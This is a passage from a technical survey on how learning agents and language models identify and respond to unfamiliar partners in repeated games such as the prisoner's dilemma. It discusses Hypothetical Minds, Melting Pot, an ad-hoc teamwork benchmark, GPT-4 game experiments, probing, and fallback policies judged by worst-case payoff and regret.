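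The trigger for learning is also a problem outside competitive games. The prisoner's dilemma has no win rate, but a designer could compare the agent's points with what it expects to earn. That would work in Example A, where the agent expects 0.8 points a round from a reciprocator and gets 0.2. It would work badly in Example B, where the agent's points fall to 0 in round 14, much as they would against a defector. Even against a real defector, the agent would go ten rounds in a row without a point 35 per cent of the time. It would therefore take a long time to tell from low earnings that the agent was missing a chance to cooperate.

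### Writing hypotheses in language

A language model can propose a description of a partner after only a few moves, without a list of types or long training. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) builds an agent around this idea and tests it mainly with GPT-4. The agent's design is the clearest of this kind because it separates writing a hypothesis from deciding whether to believe it.

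The agent plays on a grid where players collect coloured resources. In the prisoner's dilemma, one colour stands for cooperation and the other for defection. When two players meet, the game pays them according to what they have collected. After each meeting, the agent goes through the following steps:

1. It infers what its partner played. It can't see the partner's collection, so the language model works backwards from the reward.
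2. It checks the predictions that its existing hypotheses made for this meeting and updates their scores.
3. If no hypothesis has a high enough score, the language model writes a new one. Its prompt contains the history of play and up to five of the best earlier hypotheses, which it can refine.
4. It predicts the partner's next choice under each hypothesis.
5. It chooses its own next move in the light of the prediction from the hypothesis it currently trusts.

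Each hypothesis has a value V, which starts at 0. After every prediction the agent applies the rule

V ← V + 0.3 (r − V)

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. A hypothesis counts as validated once V reaches 0.7. With correct predictions only, V rises to 0.3, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76, so four in a row are enough. A single wrong prediction takes a value near 1 down to 0.4, well below the threshold, and two more correct ones bring it back to 0.71. The agent can therefore abandon a belief within one round, however long the belief has held, which an agent using Bayes' rule often can't do.

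The threshold tests absolute fit, because V depends only on a hypothesis's own record and every hypothesis can fail at once. A new hypothesis also earns credit only for predicting moves made after the language model wrote it.

If the agent has no validated hypothesis, it still acts, using the newest one, which takes account of the latest play but has not yet made a tested prediction. In the rock-paper-scissors version of the game, Cross and colleagues found that the agent's rewards were near zero or negative while it was gathering information and rose sharply around the time it validated a hypothesis. They also found that GPT-4 could sometimes identify a strategy by reasoning alone, but not reliably. Scoring and refining the hypotheses helped most against an opponent that always countered the agent's previous move.

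### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

Cross and colleagues compared Hypothetical Minds with three other language-model agents. ReAct reasons before it acts, Reflexion also reviews how its plans turned out, and PlanReAct writes an overall plan first. PlanReAct is the most useful comparison because it is Hypothetical Minds without the part that writes and tests hypotheses. The scores are average rewards over five episodes, and the payoffs differ from those in Examples A and B.

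| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | Better of ReAct and Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually cooperates | 78.7 | 78.8 | 87.2 |
| Usually defects | 21.9 | 22.5 | 24.0 |
| One of the above, chosen at random | 40.6 | 37.0 | 57.9 |
| Grim reciprocator | 31.6 | 25.2 | 29.2 |
| Grim reciprocator that forgives one defection | 27.8 | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 42.2 | 35.8 |
| Tit-for-tat with occasional defections | 46.7 | 42.0 | 41.9 |
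| Cooperates, then defects | 20.9 | 24.9 | 28.4 |
| Defects, then plays tit-for-tat if punished | 42.1 | 36.8 | 31.0 |
| Defects, then plays noisy tit-for-tat if punished | 45.3 | 40.6 | 36.6 |

Hypothetical Minds had the highest average score of the language-model agents and was the best of them in five of the ten scenarios. It beat every other method in only two, against tit-for-tat and against the defector that turns into tit-for-tat. OPRE, a reinforcement-learning method, beat it in the other eight and scored highest overall.

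Cross and colleagues offer two explanations for OPRE's lead. A fixed rule such as tit-for-tat can earn a lot in this game without identifying the partner, and OPRE probably collects resources more efficiently than Hypothetical Minds, which often crossed the map for resources when some were closer to where it started. They add that Hypothetical Minds frequently found and validated good hypotheses, so its reasoning about partners may have been better than its scores suggest.

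Hypothetical Minds and PlanReAct use the same movement planner, so poor movement can't easily explain the differences in their scores. Hypothetical Minds scored about 10 points more than PlanReAct against tit-for-tat and about 5 more against each defector that becomes cooperative when punished. These two scenarios resemble the situation that causes persistent defection, except that the partner changes in response to the agent's defection, while the partner in Example B changes on its own.

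Hypothetical Minds came last of the four language-model agents against the partner that cooperates and then defects, the scenario closest to continued trust. The cause may be the agent's willingness to cooperate after a defection. Cross and colleagues partly credit this willingness for the agent's success with tit-for-tat, because it breaks cycles of retaliation. It would lose points to a partner that had stopped cooperating for good, though they did not test this. The scoring rule is unlikely to be the cause, since one unexpected defection is enough to withdraw validation from "my partner cooperates".

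The scenarios may also be easier than they look. Tit-for-tat and grim reciprocation are among the best-known strategies in game theory, and GPT-4's training text almost certainly described both. Cross and colleagues treat the model's background knowledge as part of the agent's prior. Good scores against these partners could be evidence that a language model has learned a very long list of types, but not that it can describe a partner unlike any on that list. The quality of the hypotheses also depends on the model. GPT-4 did significantly better than GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and all three are far weaker than the models of 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to what the same design could achieve now.

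### Generating a policy from stored behaviour

A later method generates network weights instead of sentences. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) store what other agents did in earlier situations. During play, their agent searches this memory for situations like its current one and retrieves the most common action for each of the other agents. A hypernetwork (a network that generates another network's weights) turns those actions into the weights of the first two layers of the agent's policy. These weights can change during the game, unlike those of a meta-learned agent.

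Wang and colleagues tested the method on several games from Melting Pot, the collection of test games that Cross and colleagues also used. In an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, it scored 12.3, and the three methods they compared it with scored 9.8, 6.1 and 5.6. Removing the hypernetwork lowered its score to 6.65, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. These scores are not comparable with those of Hypothetical Minds, which played a two-player version.

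The policy is new, but the agent builds it from the closest behaviour in its memory, so it can still treat an unfamiliar partner as a familiar one. The search also uses only the agent's current observation, so two partners with very different histories could lead it to the same stored actions. Wang and colleagues assume that the other players follow a fixed scheme regardless of what the agent does, which excludes partners that become cooperative in return for cooperation.

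### Hypotheses that fit but are wrong

Forming hypotheses during play moves some of the computation from training to the game. In Cross and colleagues' tests with GPT-4, one 1,000-step episode of two-player rock-paper-scissors cost about $10 and took about 45 minutes with Hypothetical Minds, compared with $4 and 21 minutes with PlanReAct. Hypothetical Minds needs eight calls to the language model after each meeting until it validates a hypothesis, and only two afterwards, so the most expensive episodes tended to be the least successful. Wang and colleagues' method needs no language model, but its extra storage nearly doubles memory use.

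A larger drawback is the risk of believing something false, because many rules fit a short history. The 65,536 fixed rules based on the last two rounds each specify replies to 16 situations. In ten rounds, the agent can see its partner's replies to at most eight of those situations, so at least 256 rules fit every move. These rules predict different replies in the situations that have not come up.

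Requiring four correct predictions removes some of these rules, but others can still pass by chance. Suppose Hypothetical Minds is tracking six false hypotheses, and each has a 50 per cent chance of predicting the partner's next move, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets its first four predictions right is 32 per cent. A designer could raise the threshold, but the agent would then spend more of the game acting on untested hypotheses.

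The scoring rule can also fail to identify a true hypothesis. In Example A, a language model might correctly write that the partner cooperates at random 60 per cent of the time. The best prediction from this hypothesis is cooperation in every round, which is right 60 per cent of the time, so V averages only 0.2 and rarely reaches 0.7. If the agent keeps cooperating, "my partner is a reciprocator" makes the same predictions and gets the same score. Likelihoods could separate the two hypotheses because they reflect how confident each prediction was, while this rule only counts whether the prediction was right.

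In Example B, new hypotheses give the agent a chance it did not have before. Suppose the agent has been defecting since round 3 and, after round 4, writes that its partner now cooperates whatever the agent does. This hypothesis predicts every move from round 5 to round 13, and its value reaches 0.96. In round 14 the partner copies the agent's defection, and the value drops to 0.37. The language model then has to explain the change, and might write that the partner has gone back to defecting or that the partner has started copying the agent's last move.

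If the agent acts on the second explanation, it cooperates in round 15, sees the partner cooperate in round 16 and can keep cooperating until near the end. If it acts on the first explanation, which is false, it keeps defecting. The partner then defects in rounds 15 to 18, as both explanations predict, and the first explanation passes the threshold. The agent could distinguish the two only by cooperating for a round, and the scoring rule gives it no reason to do so.

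## Do trained agents misidentify partners, or not identify them at all?

The remedies described so far assume that an agent does badly with an unfamiliar partner because it has settled on the wrong type. But the agent may instead play one average policy with everyone, and then a test of fit can't help because its actions don't depend on who its partner is. It may also identify its partner correctly and respond badly, a problem that better hypotheses can't fix.

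### Three agents with the same score

Suppose three agents have trained with the reciprocator and the defector from Example A, and 70 per cent of their training partners were reciprocators. Each agent then meets the partner that cooperates at random in 60 per cent of rounds.

The misidentifying agent mistakes this partner for a reciprocator and cooperates. The averaging agent ignores the history of play and cooperates with everyone, which is the best it can do without identifying its partner. In this pool, steady cooperation earns an average of 0.32 points a round and steady defection earns 0.2. The clumsy agent works out that its partner cooperates 60 per cent of the time whatever happens, but it has never learned to defect against such a partner, so it cooperates too.

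All three agents earn 0.2 points a round, although defection would earn 1.2. Once their play stabilizes, they also make the same moves. A researcher can tell them apart only by testing them with other partners or by checking what they predict this partner will do.

| Agent | Points a round, Example A partner | Points a round, familiar defector | Expected cooperation after the agent cooperates | Expected cooperation after the agent defects |
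|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentifying | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% | 10% |
| Averaging | 0.2 | −0.8 | 66% | 10% |
| Clumsy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% | 60% |

The last two columns give expectations about the Example A partner. For the averaging agent, they are averages over the training pool.

The agents also behave differently over time. A misidentifying agent changes its play in the opening rounds as evidence builds up, then settles into the response it learned for one familiar partner. An averaging agent plays the same way in round 90 as in round 1. A clumsy agent's predictions improve during the game, but its score stays low. Telling each agent who its partner was would help the misidentifying agent but not the clumsy one.

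An average policy can still react to what a partner does. Tit-for-tat depends only on the partner's last move, yet it cooperates with reciprocators and defects against defectors without identifying either. An agent's choices are evidence of identification only if they change with the earlier history when the last round is the same.

### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

Melting Pot is a collection of games for testing trained agents with partners they have never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second version, which has more than 50 games and more than 250 test scenarios. Researchers may train their agents in a game however and for as long as they like. In a test scenario, the trained agents (the focal population) fill some of the player slots, and unfamiliar agents (the background population) fill the rest. The main measure is the average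 return of the focal players.

To compare results across games, Agapiou and colleagues rescale each return:

score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

An agent that moves at random usually gets the lowest return, and an "exploiter", which trained for a billion steps on the test scenario itself, usually gets the highest.

Cross and colleagues tested Hypothetical Minds in a two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players collect resources that stand for cooperation or defection. When one player hits the other with a beam, the game uses the proportions of each player's resources as its probabilities of cooperating and defecting, and gives each player the expected reward. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, and mutual defection earns each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Both collections then reset to one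 resource of each kind, and the players start collecting again. Trained agents usually have more than 50 of these encounters in an episode.

The game has ten scenarios, numbered from 0 to 9. Three of them involve a partner that changes:

- In scenario 7, the partner cooperates for a while and then defects. Agapiou and colleagues recommend tit-for-tat or grim reciprocation, since this partner would exploit an agent that always cooperated.
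- In scenario 8, the partner defects until the agent punishes it by defecting, then plays tit-for-tat. The agent should punish it and then start cooperating once the partner is cooperating consistently.
- Scenario 9 is the same, except that the partner's tit-for-tat includes occasional defections, so the agent also has to be more forgiving.

Scenario 7 tests for continued trust, and scenarios 8 and 9 test for persistent defection, but an agent can do well or badly in all of them without identifying its partner. In scenario 7, an agent that always defects earns up to 5 points an encounter while its partner cooperates and about 1 afterwards, which is the best available result. In scenario 8, the same agent punishes its partner, which then switches to tit-for-tat and copies the agent's defections for the rest of the episode. This looks like persistent defection, although the agent has no belief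 about its partner.

The baseline agents in the 2022 report could easily have learned such a policy. In each training run for this game, five agents learned by playing one another and never met a scripted partner. Weis and colleagues later found that agents trained only against another learner fell into mutual defection.

Agapiou and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: ACB, a standard actor-critic method; V-MPO, a more elaborate general-purpose method; and OPRE, which was designed for games with several players. They plotted the results for individual scenarios as learning curves and summarised each game by its average score. Across all the games, ACB did best, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE. In the first version of Melting Pot, the order had been V-MPO, OPRE, ACB. They think that ACB gained most from a new component that rescales rewards during training, which is unrelated to identifying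 partners.

"Prosocial" versions of the agents, which were trained with shared rewards, did worse than the selfish versions overall but best in the prisoner's dilemma. Sharing rewards makes an agent more willing to cooperate, which could raise its score with partners that reciprocate even if it is no better at recognising them.

Scores in this game also depend on physical skill, which may partly explain OPRE's lead over Hypothetical Minds. Suppose the partner has collected five defection resources, so that it defects with probability 6/7. An agent that has also collected five earns 1.41 points from the encounter. An agent that has correctly decided to defect, but is hit by its partner before collecting anything, plays half cooperation and half defection and earns 1 point. An agent that collects slowly will also have fewer encounters in an episode.

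The rescaled scores can also be misleading. In Coins, another Melting Pot game, none of the trained agents learned to cooperate, but the random agent did so badly that the trained agents all received high scores. In one cooking scenario, the random agent did better than every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of its competent partners.

### A benchmark where agents did not adapt

Return over time is more informative than a single average, because an agent that is learning about its partner should usually improve. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the ICRL4AHT benchmark, in which two players in a kitchen cook and deliver dishes for a shared reward. Each player sees only a small area around itself, the recipe changes after every correct delivery, and the players lose points for a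 wrong delivery.

The researchers created 80 training partners by reinforcement learning, using four methods that are meant to produce varied behaviour. They trained a new agent with each partner and recorded its progress from random play to competence. From these records, they trained two kinds of meta-learned transformer:

- Algorithm Distillation (AD) learns to predict the next action in the records. Because the recorded agents improve from one episode to the next, AD should learn to improve in the same way.
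- The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) sees a sample of play with a partner and learns to predict what the fully trained agent would do.

The test partners followed hand-written rules and came in four families, which differed in how much a partner could do alone. Jing and colleagues compared the two groups of partners in the same situations and found that the groups usually chose different actions more than half the time. The table gives average returns in two of the six kitchens.

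| Partner family | Simple kitchen: AD | Simple kitchen: DPT | Simple kitchen: random | Wide kitchen: AD | Wide kitchen: DPT | Wide kitchen: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes very little | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.6 | −18.0 | −23.4 | 0.0 |
| Stays in its own area | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 | −3.6 | −11.1 | 0.0 |
| Follows a fixed sequence | 9.8 | 10.0 | 5.1 | −3.5 | −19.8 | 0.0 |
| Works independently | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.2 | −6.3 | −9.3 | 0.0 |

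Over all six kitchens, AD averaged 8.1, while DPT and random play both averaged 7.4. Even the high scores are poor evidence of teamwork. In four of the kitchens, both trained agents scored exactly 40.0 with the most independent partners, which an agent could do by staying out of the way. The random agent scored between 35.2 and 40.0 with the same partners.

Each test partner played 100 episodes with the agent, but the average return over the last 20 episodes was little different from the average over the first 20. Jing and colleagues conclude that the agents do not infer who their partner is and seem to follow a fixed, average policy.

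The flat curves are strong evidence against the agents gradually learning about their partners, but weaker evidence against quick misidentification. AD updates its record of play at every step, so it could settle on a wrong type early in the first episode and keep it for the other 99. DPT adds play to its record only at the end of each episode, so a wrong identification would first affect its play in episode 2. If its return then fell by 20 points and stayed there, its average over the first 20 episodes would be only 1 point higher than its average over the last 20.

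Jing and colleagues also tested the agents in familiar kitchens with new partners made by reinforcement learning, like those used in training. The agents earned moderately higher returns than with the hand-written partners, but still showed no strong improvement from episode to episode. Unfamiliar behaviour may therefore explain part of the low returns, but it can't be the main reason the agents failed to adapt. This result is the study's best evidence for an average policy, because an agent that identified familiar kinds of partner and misread only strangers should have adapted better here.

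Training may never have taught the agents to adapt. Each recorded history contains 146 episodes of 100 steps, but the transformers' context window covers only 500 steps by default, or five episodes. If the recorded agent's return rose evenly from 0 to 40, it would rise by only about 1.4 points over five episodes, which AD could easily fail to detect among random variation.

However, longer records of play did not solve the problem. In the wide kitchen, AD averaged −7.9 with 500 steps, −7.6 with 1,000 and −8.8 with 2,000. DPT improved from −15.9 to −13.8 and then −8.7, but still did worse than random play. Jing and colleagues report only modest gains with up to 10,000 steps, or about 100 episodes. Larger models also had flat curves, and replacing AD's transformer with a recurrent network changed little. A method that maximised reward directly, instead of predicting actions, averaged 8.3 with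 the hand-written partners.

When the researchers added the partner's actions to the agents' input, the worst scores in the wide kitchen improved from −18.0 to −2.2 for AD and from −23.4 to −14.5 for DPT. The agents still didn't improve as they played more episodes. They may have been reacting to what the partner had just done, as tit-for-tat does, without building a model of the partner.

Lack of skill at the game probably contributed as well. A negative return means the team lost more points through wrong deliveries than it gained through right ones, and an agent can deliver the wrong dish because it has misread the recipe rather than its partner. The agents also scored below random play in kitchens they had not seen in training, where AD averaged 2.6 and DPT 6.9, compared with 8.0 for random play. Jing and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had memorised features of the training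 kitchens.

These results do not show that trained agents in general fail to identify partners. Charakorn and colleagues' agent did adapt to new partners in the lever game, where it had only five actions and immediate feedback. In the kitchen, an agent must carry out long sequences of actions and cannot see most of what its partner does.

The kitchen game is also purely cooperative. An agent with an average policy may get in its partner's way, but the partner has no reason to exploit it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner can exploit any policy that always cooperates, so training would put more pressure on the agent to tell partners apart.

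### Language models in repeated games

Researchers can ask a language model directly what it expects its partner to do. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-4 in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. They described the rules and payoffs in plain text, gave the two options neutral names, and added the results of earlier rounds to the prompt before each new choice. Every game lasted ten rounds.

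In the prisoner's dilemma, one scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated with it after the defection. The result was the same when the researchers reordered or renamed the options, or described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins.

Misidentification may not be the cause of this persistent defection. In a further test, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and then cooperate. GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points possible. The partner's later cooperation did not depend on what GPT-4 did, so a selfish player had no reason to return it. The same is true of rounds 4 to 13 in Example B. GPT-4 may have misread its partner in the original game, but its defection is not evidence that it did, because a correct reading would have led to the same moves.

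GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3 when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. It may have reinterpreted the first defection as an accident and expected cooperation to last. Or the prompt could have made forgiveness seem more appropriate without changing what GPT-4 expected the other player to do.

A second game gave clearer evidence. In the Battle of the Sexes, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two players earn points only if they choose the same option, but each scores higher with a different one. The scripted partner alternated between the two options, while GPT-4 kept choosing the one that gave it the higher score, so it earned nothing in half the rounds.

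Akata and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move as well as choose its own. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, or from round 3 when it saw the same game as an outside observer. This fits the clumsy agent, which understands its partner but doesn't act on what it knows. When the researchers had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began alternating with its partner from round 6.

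However, asking GPT-4 for a prediction may create the very belief the question is meant to measure. GPT-4 could work out the pattern when prompted to, but it may not have done so when it only had to choose. In that case, its behavior in the original game would have been closer to the averaging agent's. The improvement after predicting first fits either explanation.

Other experiments show how much a model's behaviour can depend on its instructions. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), researchers paired GPT players for five rounds and told each one to be selfish or to care about fairness. Two fair players cooperated almost all the time, but when a fair player met a selfish one, the cooperation rate was below 20 per cent. Both kinds of player rarely cooperated again after a round of mutual defection. The researchers consider this consistent with Akata and colleagues' results, but it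 doesn't show whether the players had misjudged their opponents or were just following their instructions.

GPT-4's refusal to forgive is not typical of all language models either. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were more inclined to cooperate than people who played the same game. The experiment included opponents that cooperated at random, like the partner in Example A, and varied how often they did so, which lets researchers see whether a model changes its behaviour as its opponent becomes more cooperative or treats every opponent alike.

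All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Kang's 2026 simulations used a newer model, but only with opponents whose strategies were on its list of candidate strategies.

### Reading beliefs from the network

Most meta-learned agents can't answer questions about their partners. A researcher can instead train a probe, a small separate model that tries to recover information from the agent's memory. If x is the memory state, a simple probe for the partner's type calculates

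P(type k | x) = exp(wₖ · x + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

The researcher records memory states from games with known partners and fits the probe's weights wₖ and constants bₖ, while the agent's weights stay fixed. If the probe correctly identifies familiar partners in new games, the memory contains information about who the partner is.

A probe of this kind can't show that the agent has misidentified an unfamiliar partner. Its probabilities must add up to 1 over the familiar types, so it will classify the partner as one of them even if the agent's memory matches none. A posterior over an incomplete list of partner types has the same flaw.

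It is safer to train the probe to predict the partner's behaviour. For the Example A partner, the probe could estimate the chance that the partner cooperates after the agent cooperates and after the agent defects. These estimates should be about 90 and 10 per cent for the misidentifying agent, and 60 and 60 for the clumsy one. For the averaging agent, the probe may get no useful information from memory and give the pool averages of 66 and 10 instead. The researcher should fit the probe to a wider range of partners than the agent trained with, because otherwise the probe may never learn to give estimates of 60 and 60.

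Even if a probe succeeds, the agent may not use the information, because a network can store something about its partner that has no effect on its actions.

### Swapping histories

A more direct method is to change what the agent remembers and see whether its next move changes. Suppose an agent has cooperated for 20 rounds, and its partner cooperated in the last one. In one version of the history, the partner cooperated in 18 of the 20 rounds, and in the other, only 2. An explicit agent that began with the reciprocator and the defector equally likely would favor "reciprocator" by 9¹⁶ to 1 after the first history and "defector" by the same odds after the second, so it would cooperate after the first and defect after the second. Tit-for-tat and the averaging agent would each make the same move after both histories.

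The researcher can replace the recorded history given to a transformer, or copy a recurrent network's memory state from one game into another. The histories should come from games the agent might have played. A trained agent would rarely cooperate for 20 rounds with a partner that kept defecting, so such a history could produce odd behaviour simply because it is unusual.

The same method can test for misidentification. If the agent responds to a history with the unfamiliar partner the way it responds to a typical history with a reciprocator, but not to one with a defector, it is probably treating the partner as a reciprocator. Because the same response can suit different partners, the researcher should repeat the comparison at many points in the game.

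Jing and colleagues could apply this test to their agents. They measured how often different partners chose different actions in the same situation. They could also show an agent the same situation after histories with different partners and count how often its action changed. If it almost never changed, the agent would be following an average policy. Frequent changes would mean that the agent was identifying partners in some way, despite the flat curves.

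### Blinding the opponent model

Some agents have a separate component that predicts what an opponent will do. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) switched off this component after training to test whether such an agent relies on it during play.

In their game, two players compete to collect food on a grid, and each can see only part of the grid. The component, a transformer, uses the opponent's recent movements to produce a heatmap of where the opponent is probably going. The agent receives this heatmap along with its other observations. Petran and Edelkamp compared it with a similar agent that had no heatmap, after both had trained against an opponent that heads for the nearest food. They blinded the agent to the predictions by setting every value in the heatmap to zero.

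The table shows how many more pieces of food the agent with a heatmap collected than the agent without one, on a map with seven pieces. These results come from the setting where both agents trained reliably.

| Opponent | Visibility | Advantage with heatmap | Advantage when blinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the nearest food (training opponent) | Low | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Heads for the nearest food (training opponent) | High | +0.41 | −0.07 |
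| Chooses food at random | Low | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Chooses food at random | High | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracks the agent | Low | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracks the agent | High | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Blinding removed the agent's whole advantage in five of the six cases, though it had almost none against the tracking opponent to begin with. The effect was largest when visibility was low and the agent could learn least about its opponent from its other observations. Against the training opponent, the agent's average fell from 3.33 to 2.23 pieces of food.

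In a setting where training was less stable, the agent often kept much of its advantage after blinding. It still collected 0.28 to 0.92 more pieces of food than the agent that had never had a heatmap. The component had made training more stable, and that benefit remained after the researchers switched it off. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show that an agent uses its opponent model while it plays.

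Petran and Edelkamp trained only three copies of each agent in each setting. The agent also never received an all-zero heatmap in training, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. The opponent that chooses food at random was new to the agent, but the heatmap component had already been trained on its behaviour. The experiment shows that the agent acted on predictions about its opponent, but not how it would respond to a type of opponent that was new to every part of the system.

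Replacing the heatmap with a realistic one from another game would avoid giving the agent unfamiliar input. A researcher could also supply the opponent's true destination. If the agent then did much better, its predictions had been at fault, and if it did no better, the problem would be how it used them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, blinding could even raise the score of an agent that has misidentified its partner. Suppose the agent in Example A cooperates only if the gain it expects in the next round exceeds the points it gives up by cooperating. Once it is nearly certain that it faces a reciprocator, it expects to gain about 1.6 points by giving up 1, so it cooperates and earns 0.2 a round. If a researcher holds its belief at 50 per cent, the expected gain falls to 0.8, so it defects and earns 1.2 a round. Blinding would make no difference to an averaging agent, which never used such a belief.

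### A direct test in the prisoner's dilemma

Jing and colleagues studied a cooperative game, and Petran and Edelkamp a competitive one. Akata and colleagues separated prediction from action in a game with partly conflicting interests, but they tested a language model playing with a simple alternating partner. None of these studies measured what a meta-learned agent believes about an unfamiliar partner in the prisoner's dilemma.

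Weis and colleagues' PPI agents would be good subjects for such a test because a researcher can read their network's predictions without a probe. The partner in Example B would be a suitable opponent because it changes its rule during the game, which no fixed partner in the training pool does.

The researcher could stop the game after round 14, have the network predict the partner's reply to a cooperative move, and compare this prediction with those it makes for familiar partners. If the prediction is the same regardless of the earlier history, the network is not identifying its partners. If the prediction depends on the history but is defection, as it is for a familiar defector, the network has misidentified this partner. If the network correctly predicts cooperation but the agent still defects for most of the remaining rounds, the agent has understood its partner and responded badly.

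## How to act towards an unidentified partner

A player that can't identify its partner still has to move, unlike a classifier, which can decline to label an image it can't identify. Some games include a harmless move, such as the safe action in Keurulainen and colleagues' smaller game, which never lost points. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cautious move is defection, which never earns less than 0 in a round. But a reciprocating partner responds by defecting too, so an agent that defects because it is unsure can cause a partner that was willing to cooperate to defect.

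### Fallback policies over 100 rounds

An agent might fail to identify any of these four partners. The first plays tit-for-tat. The second, the late defector, cooperates for 50 rounds and then defects, whatever the agent does. The third, the random partner from Example A, defects in 40 per cent of rounds regardless. The fourth, the late reciprocator, defects for 10 rounds, cooperates in round 11 and then copies the agent's previous move.

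With the payoffs used here, the agent's total depends only on how often each player cooperates:

total = 2 × (partner's cooperative moves) − (agent's cooperative moves)

| Fallback policy | Tit-for-tat | Late defector | Random partner | Late reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 2 | 100 | 120 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 100 | 49 | 60 | 44 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 100 | 48 | 36 | 87 |
| Always cooperate | 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
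| Best possible | 101 | 100 | 120 | 91 |

An agent that always defects gets 2 points each time its partner cooperates, which the four partners do 1, 50, 60 and 1 times respectively. An agent that always cooperates loses 100 points through its own moves and gets back 200, 100, 120 and 180 points from the same partners.

An agent that plays tit-for-tat earns 50 points with the late defector, then loses 1 in round 51. Against the random partner, it cooperates about 60 times, which leaves it about 60 of the 120 points. With the late reciprocator, it loses 1 point in round 1 and then defects. In round 11, the partner cooperates while the agent is still copying the defection of round 10. From then on each copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting for the remaining 90 rounds. The agent alternately earns 2 points and loses 1, for a total of 45 over those rounds.

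Tit-for-two-tats breaks this cycle because it doesn't retaliate after a single defection. It loses 2 points at the start, gains 2 in round 11, loses 1 in round 12 and then earns 1 a round for 88 rounds. Waiting for a second defection gains 43 points with the late reciprocator but loses 24 with the random partner.

### Worst-case payoff and regret

One way to choose a fallback is by its worst-case payoff, the least it could earn against any partner. Always defecting guarantees 0, the highest guarantee possible in this game, while always cooperating guarantees only −100. Tit-for-tat is almost as safe as always defecting. It cooperates once at the start and afterwards only in return for a cooperative move, which has already earned it 2 points, so its total can't fall below −1. Similarly, tit-for-two-tats can't fall below −2, because it makes at most two cooperative moves in response to each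 of its partner's.

Regret measures what an agent missed. It is the difference between the best possible score against a partner and the score the agent got.

| Fallback policy | Lowest payoff against any partner | Largest regret among the four partners |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 99 |
| Tit-for-tat | −1 | 60 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | −2 | 84 |
| Always cooperate | −100 | 100 |

A designer who considers only the worst case will choose constant defection, giving up 98 points with a tit-for-tat partner to avoid a possible loss of 1. A designer who wants to minimise the largest regret will choose tit-for-tat, and one who wants the highest average score will choose tit-for-two-tats if the four partners are equally common. These regrets depend on which partners are included. Against a partner that always cooperates, tit-for-tat's regret would also be 100.

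The definition of regret matters as much as the choice to use it. External regret, the usual version, measures how much more the agent would have earned by acting differently if the partner's moves had stayed the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection always earns 1 point more against the same move, so external regret equals the number of times the agent cooperated. An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat throughout has an external regret of 100, while one that always defects has none, so an algorithm that minimises external regret learns to defect.

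The error is to assume that the partner would have made the same moves anyway. One early deviation can change an opponent's play long afterwards, even if every player has a limited memory (*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, 2026). *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) instead uses adaptive regret, which replays the game with the partner free to respond. By this measure, always defecting against tit-for-tat has a regret of 98 compared with always cooperating.

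A designer wants a fallback with low adaptive regret, but no learning algorithm can guarantee that against every partner. In one of Loftin and Oliehoek's examples, the agent has two actions and could face either of two partners. One partner gives it 2 points a round as long as it has only ever chosen the first action, and the other does the same for the second action. A single wrong choice permanently reduces the reward to 1 point a round. The first move can already cause this loss, so an agent that picks its first action at random and repeats it averages 1.5 points a round.

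Their main theorem shows that forgiveness doesn't remove the problem. It concerns endless games in which the agent scores 1 for matching its partner's action and 0 otherwise. The partners are forgiving, meaning that the long-run payoff from committing to an action never depends on earlier play. Even so, for any learning algorithm there is a partner against which the algorithm's average score stays well below what the best single action would earn. With ten actions, the gap is about 0.32 points a round.

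The proof constructs the partner from the algorithm. If the algorithm eventually settles on one action, the partner moves at random until this has almost certainly happened, and from then on rewards only an action the algorithm was unlikely to choose. If the algorithm never stops exploring, the partner calculates how long the algorithm will probably stay with its current action and starts matching it only after that.

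Real partners rarely have such detailed knowledge of the agent, and for some algorithms no computer program could act as the partner. But ordinary learners can cause a milder form of the same problem. A partner that responds to the agent's average past behaviour may need to see more than 30 rounds of a new action to outweigh 30 rounds of the old one, so an agent that tries cooperation for only ten rounds will conclude that it doesn't work. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest looking for guarantees that cover only partners with a reason to adapt as they do.

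### A generalist until the partner is known

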